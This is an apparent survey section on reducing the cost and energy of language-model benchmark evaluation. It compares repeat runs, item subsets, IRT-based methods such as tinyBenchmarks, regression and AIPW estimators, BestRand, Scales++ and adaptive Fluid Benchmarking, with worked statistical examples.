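New items are expensive, so running each item more than once can save money. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of runs is √((B/A) × (cost of a new item ÷ cost of one answer)). In the worked example, if a new item costs as much as 100 answers, the best number is about eight. But this formula minimises financial cost, and writing an item usually takes little electricity compared with running it many times. An evaluator who wants to minimise energy use should therefore prefer new items where possible.

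**The evaluator is comparing similar models.** Testing both models on the same items cancels much of the variation between items, but not the variation between repeat answers. Suppose two models both have A = 0.15 and B = 0.10, and their chances of success on each item have a correlation of 0.8. The item part of the variance is then 2 × 0.15 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.06, and the answer part is 2 × 0.10 = 0.20. On 200 items, going from one run to four cuts the error of the difference by 35%, from 3.6 points to 2.3, but cuts the error of a single model's score by only 16%. Running 800 items once would reduce the error of the difference further, to 1.8 points, with the same number of answers.

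Wang found this pattern in real benchmarks. In paired comparisons at temperatures of 0.7 to 1, variation in a model's answers to the same item usually added more noise than the choice of items. On HumanEval, combining pairing with averaging across repeat runs reduced the smallest detectable difference to 2 to 4 points.

**The evaluator needs to measure how repeatable the answers are.** One run per item can't show this, but a second run on some of the items can. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, used recorded results for 880 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench, with five runs each. From these 4,400 answers, they drew one for every task and a second for 220 tasks chosen at random, 1,100 in all. If the first and second answers rarely disagree, the confidence interval can be narrower. In 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average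 than with 1,100 answers drawn at random, and the median reduction was 30.6%. These intervals are for the score from all 4,400 answers, not for performance on new tasks.

On some multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can remove B without repeat runs by using the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score. In the worked example, 120 items scored this way would be as precise as 200 scored right or wrong. The method doesn't work for models that reason before answering, or for APIs that don't return probabilities.

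Lowering the temperature also makes answers more repeatable, but Miller advises against doing it for this reason. At zero temperature, a model that would otherwise get a true-or-false item right 60% of the time always gets it right, and one that would get it right 40% of the time always gets it wrong. This can turn variation between answers into variation between items, which repeat runs can't reduce, and can change the average score.

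### Succeeding on every try

An average success rate of 60% could mean that an agent always succeeds on 60% of tasks, or that it has a 60% chance on every task. The difference matters to a business that wants to give the agent the same kind of job every day. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed measuring pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at a task, averaged over tasks.

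In τ-bench, the agent acts as a customer-service representative for a simulated customer. It looks up orders or flights, follows company rules and changes a database, and the evaluator then checks the database's final state. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in a single try, but it succeeded in all eight tries on only about 25% of them.

GPT-4o succeeded eight times in a row on 25% of the tasks, which suggests that it could do some tasks dependably and others only some of the time. That share would have been only 2% if it had had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always succeeded or always failed on each one.

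More items can't replace repeat runs here, because measuring whether an agent succeeds on all eight tries takes at least eight tries per task. Testing all 115 shop tasks this way takes 920 conversations. If an agent succeeds on c of m tries at a task, its estimated chance of succeeding on all of k tries is the number of ways to choose k tries from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all m tries. With six successes in eight tries, the estimated chance of succeeding twice in two tries is 15/28, or 54%.

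A smaller k saves energy but sets a lower standard. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the test to Southeast Asian languages, uses three tries per task and divides the share of tasks solved on all three by the average success rate. It also uses corrected versions of the shop and airline tasks, so its results aren't directly comparable with the 2024 figures. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a 2026 finding that agents' reliability has improved only slightly as they have become more capable, so average scores alone may still make agents look more reliable than they are.

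### Fewer items or fewer subjects

Large benchmarks often combine many tests, and an evaluator can shrink such a benchmark by dropping items from each test or dropping whole tests. Perlitz and colleagues compared these options for HELM, using results from 37 models on 16 core scenarios with about 65,000 items.

They introduced a measure called Decision Impact on Reliability, or DIoR. It estimates how much a result depends on one choice in the design of a benchmark. To test the choice of scenarios, they:

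1. drew 16 scenarios at random from HELM's 16, allowing repeats, so that some appeared twice and others not at all;
2. ranked the models on that draw and measured how closely the ranking matched the original;
3. repeated this 1,000 times and took the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the match.

Redrawing with repeats is called bootstrapping. It simulates the results HELM's designers might have got from a different but equally reasonable choice. A high DIoR means they would have changed little.

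Model scores and overall rankings were highly reliable across different choices of test items, but not across different choices of scenarios. The ranking stayed nearly the same with only a tenth of the items in each scenario. It quickly became unreliable when scenarios were dropped, so Perlitz and colleagues advise against dropping them to save computation.

The variance formula helps explain the difference. Suppose the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 10 points across scenarios, and the variance of the difference on individual items is 0.25. With 16 scenarios and 65,000 items, the standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points, almost all of which comes from the choice of scenarios. Keeping an eighth of the items in every scenario raises the error to 2.6 points. Keeping only two full scenarios uses about the same energy but raises the error to 7.1 points.

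When Perlitz and colleagues redrew the test items in HELM, models next to each other in the ranking often swapped places, so even the full benchmark couldn't reliably identify the best model. A quarter of the computation was enough to keep the average risk of a swap below 5% for models two places apart, and a hundredth or less was enough for models further apart. Flash-HELM, their staged version of the benchmark, therefore tests weak models on fewer items.

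Part of the instability came from how HELM combined its scores, and running more test items wouldn't fix that part. HELM ranked models by how often they beat other models, so adding a weaker model could change the order of two stronger ones.

HELM ran every item with three prompts, each containing a different set of worked examples. Perlitz and colleagues also found that spreading the same number of calls over more items, with a randomly chosen set of examples for each, gave more reliable results. This allowed them to cut more than half of the computation without losing reliability.

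HELM's models differed widely in ability, which makes a ranking easier to preserve. A leaderboard with many models of similar quality will probably need more items to separate them.

### Very small benchmarks

Some researchers have proposed benchmark subsets of as few as ten items. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how well such subsets rank pairs of models. For each subset, they found the minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD), which is the smallest difference in full-benchmark accuracy at which the subset ranked pairs correctly at least 80% of the time.

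The study used the results of 366 models on MMLU and 470 on three other benchmarks, and compared random subsets with four methods of choosing items. With ten items, the best method had an MDAD of 3 points on MMLU, compared with 20 points for random selection. The best method's MDAD was 3.5 points on MMLU-Pro, 6 on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and 6.5 on GPQA.

Careful selection helps most when the subset is very small. With about 250 items or more, random sampling was competitive with the other methods on the three larger benchmarks, and the MDAD was 2 points or less. For MMLU-Pro, 250 items are about 2% of the benchmark, so the energy saving is close to 98%. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, a survey of 119 papers on shrinking benchmarks, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) also warn that small random subsets can give highly variable results.

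A 2-point MDAD can be too coarse to compare similar models. Among 32 models with eight billion parameters, 21% of pairs differed by no more than 2 points on MMLU-Pro, and 51% by no more than 5. Rankings from a 25-item subset, which had an MDAD of at least 5, were therefore unreliable for more than half of the pairs.

Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is also a much weaker standard than showing that one is better. In the usual approximation, ranking them that reliably requires a gap of only 0.84 standard errors. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which takes 11 times as many items. A subset of 250 items may therefore be adequate for choosing which of many training checkpoints to examine further, but too small to support a published claim of a 2-point improvement.

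### Choosing the number of items and runs

An evaluator can work backwards from the smallest difference that would change a decision. For a paired comparison, Miller's formula for the number of items is approximately:

**n = 7.85 × (item part + answer part/K)/δ²**

Here δ is the smallest difference that matters, as a fraction, so 3 points is 0.03. The variance of the difference has an item part and an answer part. The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equally good.

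1. **Decide what the result is for.** If it is about a general skill, use the formula above. If only the chosen items matter, leave out the item part. If the agent has to succeed on every one of k tries, K must be at least k.
2. **Choose δ before testing.** If a 2-point improvement wouldn't change which model a company buys, the company shouldn't spend energy looking for it.
3. **Estimate the variation.** Use earlier item-by-item results for similar models if they exist. Otherwise, run both models twice on about 100 random items. For each model, B is half the share of items on which its two runs disagree, and the answer part is the sum of the two Bs. The total variance is the share of items on which the two models disagree with each other on one run, minus the square of the difference in their scores. Subtracting the answer part leaves the item part. A pilot this small gives only rough values,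 so it is sensible to round n up.
4. **Calculate n for one run.** If the benchmark has enough items, draw n at random, from every subject it covers, and run both models on them once.
5. **Add repeat runs only if items run out.** Use all the items and raise K until the formula's n is no larger than the number available. If the item part alone requires more items than that, no number of repeat runs will be enough. The evaluator then has to find more items or accept a larger δ.

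The table applies this to the two models with an item part of 0.06 and an answer part of 0.20. The energy is for one run of both models, with 10,000-token answers.

| Smallest difference that matters | Items needed with one run | Energy for both models | If only 1,000 items exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 205 | 2.7 kWh | One run of 205 items |
| 5 points | 817 | 11 kWh | One run of 817 items |
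| 3 points | 2,268 | 30 kWh | Four runs of all 1,000 |
| 1 point | About 20,400 | 272 kWh | Impossible |

With only 1,000 items, detecting a 3-point difference takes 4,000 answers per model instead of 2,268, which uses 76% more energy. With 500 items, an evaluator can't detect that difference, no matter how many times they run them.

Miller's example, which assumes no variation between answers, requires 969 items to detect a 3-point difference, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. Because of an arithmetic slip, the example uses an item part of 1/9 instead of the 1/12 that its stated assumptions give. Correcting this reduces the requirement to 727 items. His advice is still reasonable because most evaluations have variation between answers and therefore need more items than his example does.

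The evaluator should fix the number of test items (n) and repeat runs (K) before looking at the results. Adding items until a difference becomes significant raises the risk of a false alarm above 5%, so tests that stop early need different rules.

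## Choosing a smaller fixed test set

An evaluator can save most of the energy in a benchmark run by testing a model, called the target model, on k of the benchmark's N items and estimating its score on all N. Many methods also use source models, whose results on every item are already available. The evaluator has to decide which k items to keep and how to turn the k results into an estimate. Researchers usually judge a method by its average error, the average gap in percentage points between the estimated score and the full benchmark score. Even a method with no error would only reproduce the full benchmark score, including the sampling error that comes from having just N items.

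In their October 2026 survey, Ling and colleagues sort these methods by the information they use to choose items:

- **The items themselves.** The evaluator draws items at random, or groups them by text or by the skills they require. Nobody has to run any other model on the benchmark first, but items that look different on the page may still test the same ability.
- **Results from source models.** A table of which models got which items right can support smaller subsets or better estimates, provided that the target model succeeds and fails in similar ways.
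- **A cheap signal from the target model.** For example, the evaluator tests the target on a few items, finds the source models that behave most like it, and chooses the remaining items accordingly. This saves energy only if the signal costs much less than the tests it replaces.

In all three cases the evaluator fixes the subset before the main run, so the GPU can process the items in large batches. Adaptive tests, which choose items during the run, lose some of that efficiency. Some papers instead discard easy or uninformative items and report the score on the rest. That creates a new, harder benchmark whose scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

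### Random and stratified samples

The simplest method is to draw k items at random and report the average score. If a model gets 60% of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions right, its score on a random sample of 100 has a standard error of 4.9 points, so the estimate is off by about 3.9 points on average.

A stratified sample takes a set number of items from each subject, which prevents a random draw from including too many questions from one subject, such as law. Stratifying helps more when the model's performance differs more between subjects. If the model scores 80% in half of the subjects and 40% in the other half, stratifying a 100-item subset removes the variation between the two halves and reduces the standard error from 4.9 points to 4.5. The gain is modest even with such a large gap, but it requires no extra test items. If small subjects get as many items as large ones, the evaluator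 has to weight each subject's results as the full benchmark does.

### Anchor Points: items that stand in for others

In some benchmarks, the models that get one item right nearly always get certain other items right too. Vivek and colleagues used this in a 2024 method called Anchor Points, which grouped items by how confident models were in the correct answer. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, adapted it to ordinary scoring:

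1. Write each item as a list of ones and zeros that records which source models got it right.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to sort the items into k groups with similar lists.
3. Keep the item closest to the centre of each group.
4. Run the target model on these k items, and weight each result by its group's share of the benchmark.

Suppose 1,000 items fall into groups of 600, 300 and 100, each represented by one item. If a target model gets only the second representative wrong, its estimated score is 70%. If it gets only the first wrong, the estimate is 40%. Real subsets have more groups, but a few large ones can still make the estimate unstable.

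The groups can also reflect quirks of the source models. Maia Polo and colleagues tried several methods on 40 models specialised in fields such as programming, biology and finance, which are good at some MMLU subjects and weak in others. Their estimates worsened most when they chose items by clustering right and wrong answers.

### tinyBenchmarks and item response theory

To make the groups more robust, Maia Polo and colleagues turned to item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that test designers use for exams such as the SAT. In its simplest form, the probability that a model gets an item right is:

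**p = 1/(1 + e^−(αθ − β))**

Here θ is the model's ability, β reflects the item's difficulty, and α, the item's discrimination, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Maia Polo and colleagues let θ and α be lists of up to 15 numbers because a benchmark may draw on several abilities.

The method first estimates α and β for every item from the source models' results. It then clusters items with similar values and keeps one from each cluster. After the target model answers those items, the method finds the θ that best fits the model's results and uses it to predict the model's chance of success on each untested item. It then averages the actual results with the predictions.

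For example, take a benchmark of 1,000 items that all have α = 1. Of these, 800 are fairly easy (β = 0) and 200 are hard (β = 2). The target model answers five of each and gets five right in total. The ability that best explains this is θ = 1, which gives a 73% chance on an easy item and a 27% chance on a hard one. The estimated score is then:

**(5 + 795 × 0.731 + 195 × 0.269)/1,000 = 64%**

The plain average of 50% would have been too low because half of the tested items were hard, compared with a fifth of the full benchmark.

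The same example shows how the method can fail. When all items have the same α, θ depends only on the number of right answers, so a model that got all five hard items right and all five easy ones wrong would also get an estimate of 64%, although its results suggest a true score nearer 20%. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for models that fail simple questions but answer complicated ones correctly, and for models that are suddenly much more capable.

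The recommended version, gp-IRT, guards against bad predictions by combining the IRT estimate with the weighted average of the actual results. It gives the actual results more weight when the subset is larger or when the IRT model has poorly predicted the results of held-out source models.

Maia Polo and colleagues used public results for 395 models, three-quarters of them as source models and the rest as targets. With 100 MMLU items, the average error was about 2 points, and the error was within 4 points for all but one of the 99 target models. For the hypothetical 500-token answers used in the cost identity, testing on 100 items instead of the full set reduces the energy for one run from about 4.7 kilowatt-hours to 0.03.

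A random sample of the same size would have nearly twice the average error. But an evaluator could also get an average error of 2 points from about 380 random items without any source models, which would still save 97% of the energy, compared with 99%.

### Regression on a random sample

It is also possible to draw the items at random and put all the effort into the estimate. The evaluator looks up each source model's results on the k items and its full score, then fits a formula that predicts the full score:

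**Estimated score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k**

Each x is 1 if the model got that item right and 0 if it didn't. An item gets a large weight w if source models that solve it tend to have high full scores. With few source models, ordinary regression would fit patterns specific to those models, so researchers use ridge regression, which penalises large weights.

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared this method with ten others on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. Five of the eleven methods came from earlier work, including the plain random sample, and six were new to the problem. In the main experiment, a random three-quarters of the models served as source models. The rest were targets, which each method could test on only 50 items. Zhang and colleagues repeated every experiment 100 times.

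Using regression to predict full scores from a random sample of items reduced the error by 37% compared with averaging results on a random sample. The best method reduced it by 42%. It tried 10,000 random subsets and kept the one whose regression worked best on held-out source models. The best earlier method, gp-IRT, reduced the error by 30%. Choosing the items carefully therefore mattered much less than learning how results on a subset relate to full scores.

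Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no method beats a random sample of twice the size. But in their own averages, regression with 50 items had an error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.3 for 100 random items. With 100 items, its error was 2.1 points, the same as for 200 random items. Doubling the sample is therefore a reasonable substitute for these methods, though not always as accurate.

### When the new model is better than the old ones

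In the main experiment, the target models resembled the source models. Zhang and colleagues also simulated the situation of a developer who has just trained a better model, using the weakest half of the models as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. The table gives the average error in percentage points for both experiments.

| Method | Similar targets, 50 items | Similar targets, 200 items | Stronger targets, 50 items | Stronger targets, 200 items |
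|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| gp-IRT (tinyBenchmarks) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Random search with regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Corrected average (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The two methods that had worked best were now off by about 13 points, and testing four times as many items barely helped. If every source model scored between 30% and 60%, the regression was fitted only to scores in that range, and it will tend to predict much too low a score for a model that would score 85% on the full benchmark. The plain average doesn't use source models, so it worked as well as before.

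Zhang and colleagues also measured how closely a target model's pattern of right and wrong answers matched those of the source models. They compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance. For example, two models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of items by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5, because 84% is halfway between 68% and 100%. For nearly every method except the plain average, the error tended to be larger when the similarity was lower.

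This was a severe test, because an evaluator would normally have results from the best existing models, not just the weaker half. Maia Polo and colleagues had tested their method on the newest quarter of their models and found that it still worked well. But the recent models in their main MMLU test came out within about three weeks of each other and may not have been much stronger than the source models.

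A later test with the same collection of models was less favourable to gp-IRT. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) used the 300 oldest models as sources and the 95 newest as targets, on the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard. With about 70 items, gp-IRT had an error of 3.5 points, against 4.2 for a random sample. With about 140 items, the random sample was slightly better, and with about 570 its error was 1.4 points, against 2.5 for gp-IRT. The advantage of gp-IRT over random sampling seems to depend on using a very small subset, as well as on the source and target models being similar.

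### Correcting the sample average

One method did hold up with stronger targets. Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), which Zhang and colleagues borrowed from statistics, starts with the plain average and uses the source models only to correct for an unusually hard or easy sample:

1. Draw k items at random, run the target model on them and take its average score.
2. Use these k results to fit a formula that predicts whether the target gets an item right from how the source models did on it.
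3. Apply the formula to all N items.
4. Compare its average prediction for the untested items with its average for the tested ones, and adjust the score by the difference:

**Estimate = average score on tested items + (1 − k/N) × (average prediction for untested items − average prediction for tested items)**

Suppose a model is tested on 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items and gets 60% right. The formula predicts 57% on those items and 65% on the other 950, which suggests that the tested items are 8 points harder than the rest. Because the untested items make up 95% of the benchmark, the estimated score on the full benchmark is 60 + 0.95 × 8 = 67.6%.

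If the formula predicts 10 points too low on every item, the two predictions fall by the same amount and the correction doesn't change. If the formula can't distinguish easy items from hard ones, it predicts about the same score for every item, so the correction is close to zero and the result is close to the plain average. AIPW can therefore use weak source models without lowering a strong target's score toward theirs.

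With stronger targets and 50 items, AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but it reduced the error by only 13% on average, about as much as adding 15 random items would. With 200 items, the reduction shrank to 2%. The benefit depends on the correlation between the predictions and the target's actual results. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the error by at most 13%, and it takes a correlation of 0.7 to approach the 30% reduction they found for similar models.

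### Better item selection for similar models

Two studies from 2026 tried to improve on these results, one with better regression and the other with better random samples. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) treats each item as a possible input to a regression and looks for the inputs that best predict the full score. Its selection method, minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), starts with the item most informative about the full score, then adds items one at a time, preferring informative ones that don't duplicate those already in the subset.

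They also replaced ordinary ridge regression with a version that accounts for pairs of items, since solving two particular items together may reveal more about a model than the items' separate weights capture. This improved Anchor Points and gp-IRT too, without changing which items those methods chose.

On 13 benchmarks with answers scored right or wrong, the combination had smaller errors and ranked models more accurately than the other methods when it had 30 or 50 source models. With 15, it did poorly because there were too few results to identify the informative items. On scores that aren't simply right or wrong, such as the quality of a summary, a brute-force search through random subsets did about as well.

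Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much stronger or weaker than the source models. mRMR tends to select items of medium difficulty, and a very strong model may get all of them right. Their estimates were also too high for the worst models and too low for the best ones. When they tested predictions for more powerful models, the approach behind AIPW worked best. They recommend their own method for checkpoints and for experiments on models that aren't at the frontier, where the source and target models are similar.

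The subsets contained 5% to 15% of each benchmark. For MMLU, 5% is about 700 items, and a random sample of that size has a standard error of less than 2 points. That is precise enough for many developers to follow a training run.

### Avoiding an unlucky draw

Random samples usually work well, but occasionally one is badly unrepresentative. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, trace this to the similarity between AI models, which tend to succeed and fail on the same items. A subset with too many easy items therefore raises nearly every model's score.

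Suppose each score has a standard error of 4.9 points, and the item results of any two models have a correlation of 0.4. The average score of a large group of models has a standard error of 4.9 × √0.4 = 3.1 points, no matter how many models the evaluator tests. In roughly one draw of test items out of twenty, the group's average will be off by more than 6 points. If the shift were the same for every model, the ranking would not change, but all the scores would be wrong.

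Their remedy, BestRand, uses a few models to reject unlucky draws:

1. Draw a pool of 4k items at random, and run five probe models on it.
2. Record each probe model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 subsets of k items from the pool. The results are already on file, so this takes no more model runs.
4. Keep the subset on which the probe models' scores come closest to their averages on the pool.

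Target models then run on that subset, and the evaluator reports the plain average.

On 44 text benchmarks, with subsets of 2% to 50% of the items, BestRand had an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.5 for a single random draw. Testing about 40% more random items would give the same improvement. BestRand was also half as likely as random sampling and two clustering methods to produce an unusually large error. This second benefit is more useful to someone who will draw a subset once and use it for years.

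BestRand still performed well when the target models differed from the probe models. When older models were used to build the test set and newer ones were the targets, the average error was 1.7 points for BestRand, 2.0 for random sampling and 2.3 for tinyBenchmarks. Every method that learned from past results did worse than random sampling in this test and in those where the targets came from other model families or a different range of scores.

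The main experiments put the learning methods at a disadvantage by giving them only five source models, far fewer than their developers intended. These methods improved in a separate test with hundreds or thousands of source models, where BestRand was only comparable to the best of them. The choice of probe models made little difference, except that a set of only weak models did worse than one spread across the range of scores.

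### Is item response theory suited to AI models?

Exam boards can calibrate IRT on large numbers of students, but AI evaluators often have tens or hundreds of models and thousands of items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask whether the method still works in these conditions. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) report two obstacles to reliable results in their simulations: too few models for the number of items, and abilities that don't follow the bell curve that IRT models commonly assume.

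Running the same model again doesn't solve the shortage, because repeat runs don't add another test-taker. A second version of the same model adds less than an unrelated model would, since the two versions probably share many of their mistakes. Bean and colleagues note that metabench, a later IRT-based subset, used results from more than 5,000 models, and that its developers considered about 300 too few for a good fit.

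A single ability score can also be too simple. Takayama and Shimizu checked how much of the variation in results one underlying factor could explain within individual MMLU subjects. It explained 64% in high-school psychology, but only 26% in abstract algebra and 21% in high-school mathematics. They describe these checks as exploratory. The finding is less of a problem for tinyBenchmarks, which allows several abilities, than for tests that reduce a model to one number. However, estimating more abilities from the same few models is harder.

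IRT can still work well where the data suit it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied it to the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. Subsets chosen with IRT estimated full scores with lower error than random subsets of the same size.

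Takayama and Shimizu suggest getting more information from each source model by using the probability it assigns to the correct option, where that is available. In their simulations, adding models with these probabilities improved the estimates of item difficulty more than adding models with only right or wrong answers.

### Subsets chosen for one score

Benchmarks often report several scores for the same items. A writing test might rate both originality and clarity, and a driving test both safety and progress. A subset of the items may reproduce one score accurately but distort another.

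In *HoloCosm*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five selection methods on 15 benchmark configurations with 85 metrics in total. They chose 20% of the items to match one metric and used that subset to estimate the others. The errors were larger than with a random subset of the same size in 70.5% to 97.7% of comparisons, depending on the method. Their own method, also called HoloCosm, chooses items to match all the metrics at once, and its average error was 35% lower than that of random sampling. It requires source models with full results on every metric, and they used six of these models.

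Their metrics didn't include tokens or energy, but the same caution probably applies. Items chosen by accuracy may be longer or harder than average, and a reasoning model may write more in response. An evaluator who keeps 1% of the items can't assume that the run will use 1% of the energy, or that average energy use on the subset represents the full benchmark. Both assumptions are right on average for a random subset.

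### What it costs to build the subset

Published savings usually compare one run of the full benchmark with one run of the subset. If no suitable results exist, someone first has to run the source models on every item. Bean and colleagues give a simple formula for the total. With ℓ source models and m target models, and counting every model call as equal:

**Total cost = km + ℓN**

Running the full benchmark on every target costs mN, so the subset pays for itself when:

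**m > ℓN/(N − k)**

For MMLU, with N = 14,000, k = 100 and ℓ = 50, the break-even point is 50.4 target models, so the method saves energy from the 51st onward. When k is this small compared with N, the break-even point is just above the number of source models, and making the subset even smaller hardly changes it.

Careful selection is harder to justify against random sampling, which needs no source-model runs. About 400 random items are roughly as accurate as the 100 that Maia Polo and colleagues chose, so careful selection saves 300 answers per target model. Running 50 source models takes 700,000 answers, so selection would reduce the total only after more than 2,300 target models. Maia Polo and colleagues used about 300 source models, which would raise that figure to about 14,000. Commissioning new full runs just to choose a subset therefore rarely makes sense, though reusing existing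 runs can be worthwhile.

Scales++ doesn't need earlier results. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each item from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science the item requires. Their software clusters items with similar ratings and keeps one from each cluster. It estimates the full score by combining the weighted results on those items with a prediction of how the target model's success declines as items become more demanding on each scale.

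On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Scales++ had an error of 3.2 points with about 70 items, a point lower than random sampling. The two were nearly equal with about 140 items and the same with 570. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions with no public item-by-item results, Scales++ had an error of 3.5 points with 1% of the items, compared with 5.3 for random sampling. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2 points. This experiment had only six target models, but they included recent ones much more capable than GPT-4o, and the experiment didn't depend on having weaker models to learn from.

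The table applies these costs to a benchmark the size of MMLU. It counts model answers and, for Scales++, ratings.

| Method | Before the first target | Total for 10 targets | Total for 51 targets | Total for 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 0 | 140,000 | 714,000 | 14,000,000 |
| 100 chosen items, 50 new source runs | 700,000 | 701,000 | 705,100 | 800,000 |
| 100 chosen items, public source results | 0 | 1,000 | 5,100 | 100,000 |
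| 100 items chosen with Scales++ | 224,000 | 225,000 | 229,100 | 324,000 |
| 100 items chosen with BestRand | 2,000 | 3,000 | 7,100 | 102,000 |
| 400 random items | 0 | 4,000 | 20,400 | 400,000 |

Bean and colleagues say that Scales++ cuts the construction cost more than 18-fold compared with running 300 source models. But BestRand needs only five probe models, each answering 400 questions, so it costs less than a hundredth as much to set up as Scales++. Scales++ Lite, a cheaper version of Scales++, replaces the GPT-4o ratings with a small neural network that can rate all 28,659 leaderboard items in less than 20 minutes.

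Counting calls also doesn't account for how much energy each call uses. A rating is a single digit, while a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens to answer one question. Sixteen ratings could easily use less energy than one such answer, in which case Scales++ compares better than it does in the table. On a multiple-choice test with one-letter answers, a rating could use more energy than an answer because the rating instructions are long.

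Reusing public results requires no new model runs, but the results go out of date. A leaderboard that closed a year ago has no results from the newest models, so a method that learns from it will be applied to target models stronger than any of its source models. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend updating the subset regularly with results from newer models. If an evaluator ran every twentieth new model on all 14,000 MMLU items and the others on 100, the total saving would fall from 99% to 94%. In return, each full run would provide an up-to-date source model and a direct check on the subset's error.

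## Adaptive testing and early stopping

A fixed subset gives every model the same items, whereas an adaptive test depends on the model's early answers. The evaluator runs the model on a few items, updates the estimate of its score or ability, and then either chooses more items or stops. Choosing more informative items and stopping earlier both reduce the number of items run, but they can fail in different ways.

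### Choosing the next item

Adaptive tests borrow from computerised exams, which give harder questions to candidates who are doing well. To match items to models, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use IRT with a single ability θ. They write a for an item's discrimination and put its difficulty b on the same scale as θ, so the chance p of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−a(θ − b)), which is 50% when θ = b. An item's Fisher information measures how much an answer reveals about θ:

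**I = a² × p × (1 − p)**

An item provides the most information when p, the probability of a correct answer, is 50%, because a predictable answer reveals almost nothing. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. An item contributes at most a²/4, where a is its discrimination, so 25 well-matched items with a = 2 provide as much information as 100 with a = 1.

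Suppose a test starts at θ = 0 with four items to choose from:

| Item | a | b | Information at θ = 0 | After a right answer, θ = 0.75 | After a wrong answer, θ = −0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.5 | −1 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Medium, low discrimination | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Medium, high discrimination | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | Used | Used |
| Hard | 2 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

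The test picks the medium item with high discrimination. If the evaluator assumes beforehand that abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a right answer raises the ability estimate to 0.75 and a wrong one lowers it to −0.32. The test moves to the hard item after a right answer and to the easy one after a wrong answer.

Strong and weak models both tend to get about half of their items right on an adaptive test, so the percentage of right answers does little to distinguish them. Hofmann and colleagues report the ability estimate θ instead.

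### Fluid Benchmarking

Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, is meant mainly for testing checkpoints. They used the results of 102 models to estimate a and b for the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard. They then tested 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other models, using 10 to 500 items per benchmark.

The noise measure is the sum of the sizes of all the rises and falls in a model's score from one checkpoint to the next, divided by the net change over training. A steadily rising curve gets about 1, and a jagged one gets much more.

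| Items per benchmark | Random items, accuracy | Random items, IRT ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement came from choosing the items; IRT scoring on random items helped much less. The fixed 100-item subsets from tinyBenchmarks, which also use IRT, were noisier (30.5) than random subsets.

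IRT scoring did more than adaptive item selection to make results agree across benchmarks. Hofmann and colleagues compared each model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that tests the same skill. With 100 random items, the ranks differed by an average of 16.9 places with accuracy scoring and 10.6 with IRT scoring. Fluid Benchmarking, which combines IRT scoring with adaptive item selection, reduced the difference to 8.7.

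The size of Fluid Benchmarking's noise reduction is uncertain. Accuracy on the full benchmarks had a noise value of 23.8, which is worse than accuracy on 500 random items, even though more items should make a curve smoother. This is probably because the measure divides by the net change, so it becomes very large when a model barely improves, and a few such cases can dominate the average. It is more certain that Fluid Benchmarking reduces noise, because it beat random sampling for almost every combination of model, benchmark and subset size.

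The method can also vary the length of the test. On HellaSwag, Hofmann and colleagues ended the test once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. An early checkpoint of OLMo 7B needed about 20 items, and one midway through training needed more than 80.

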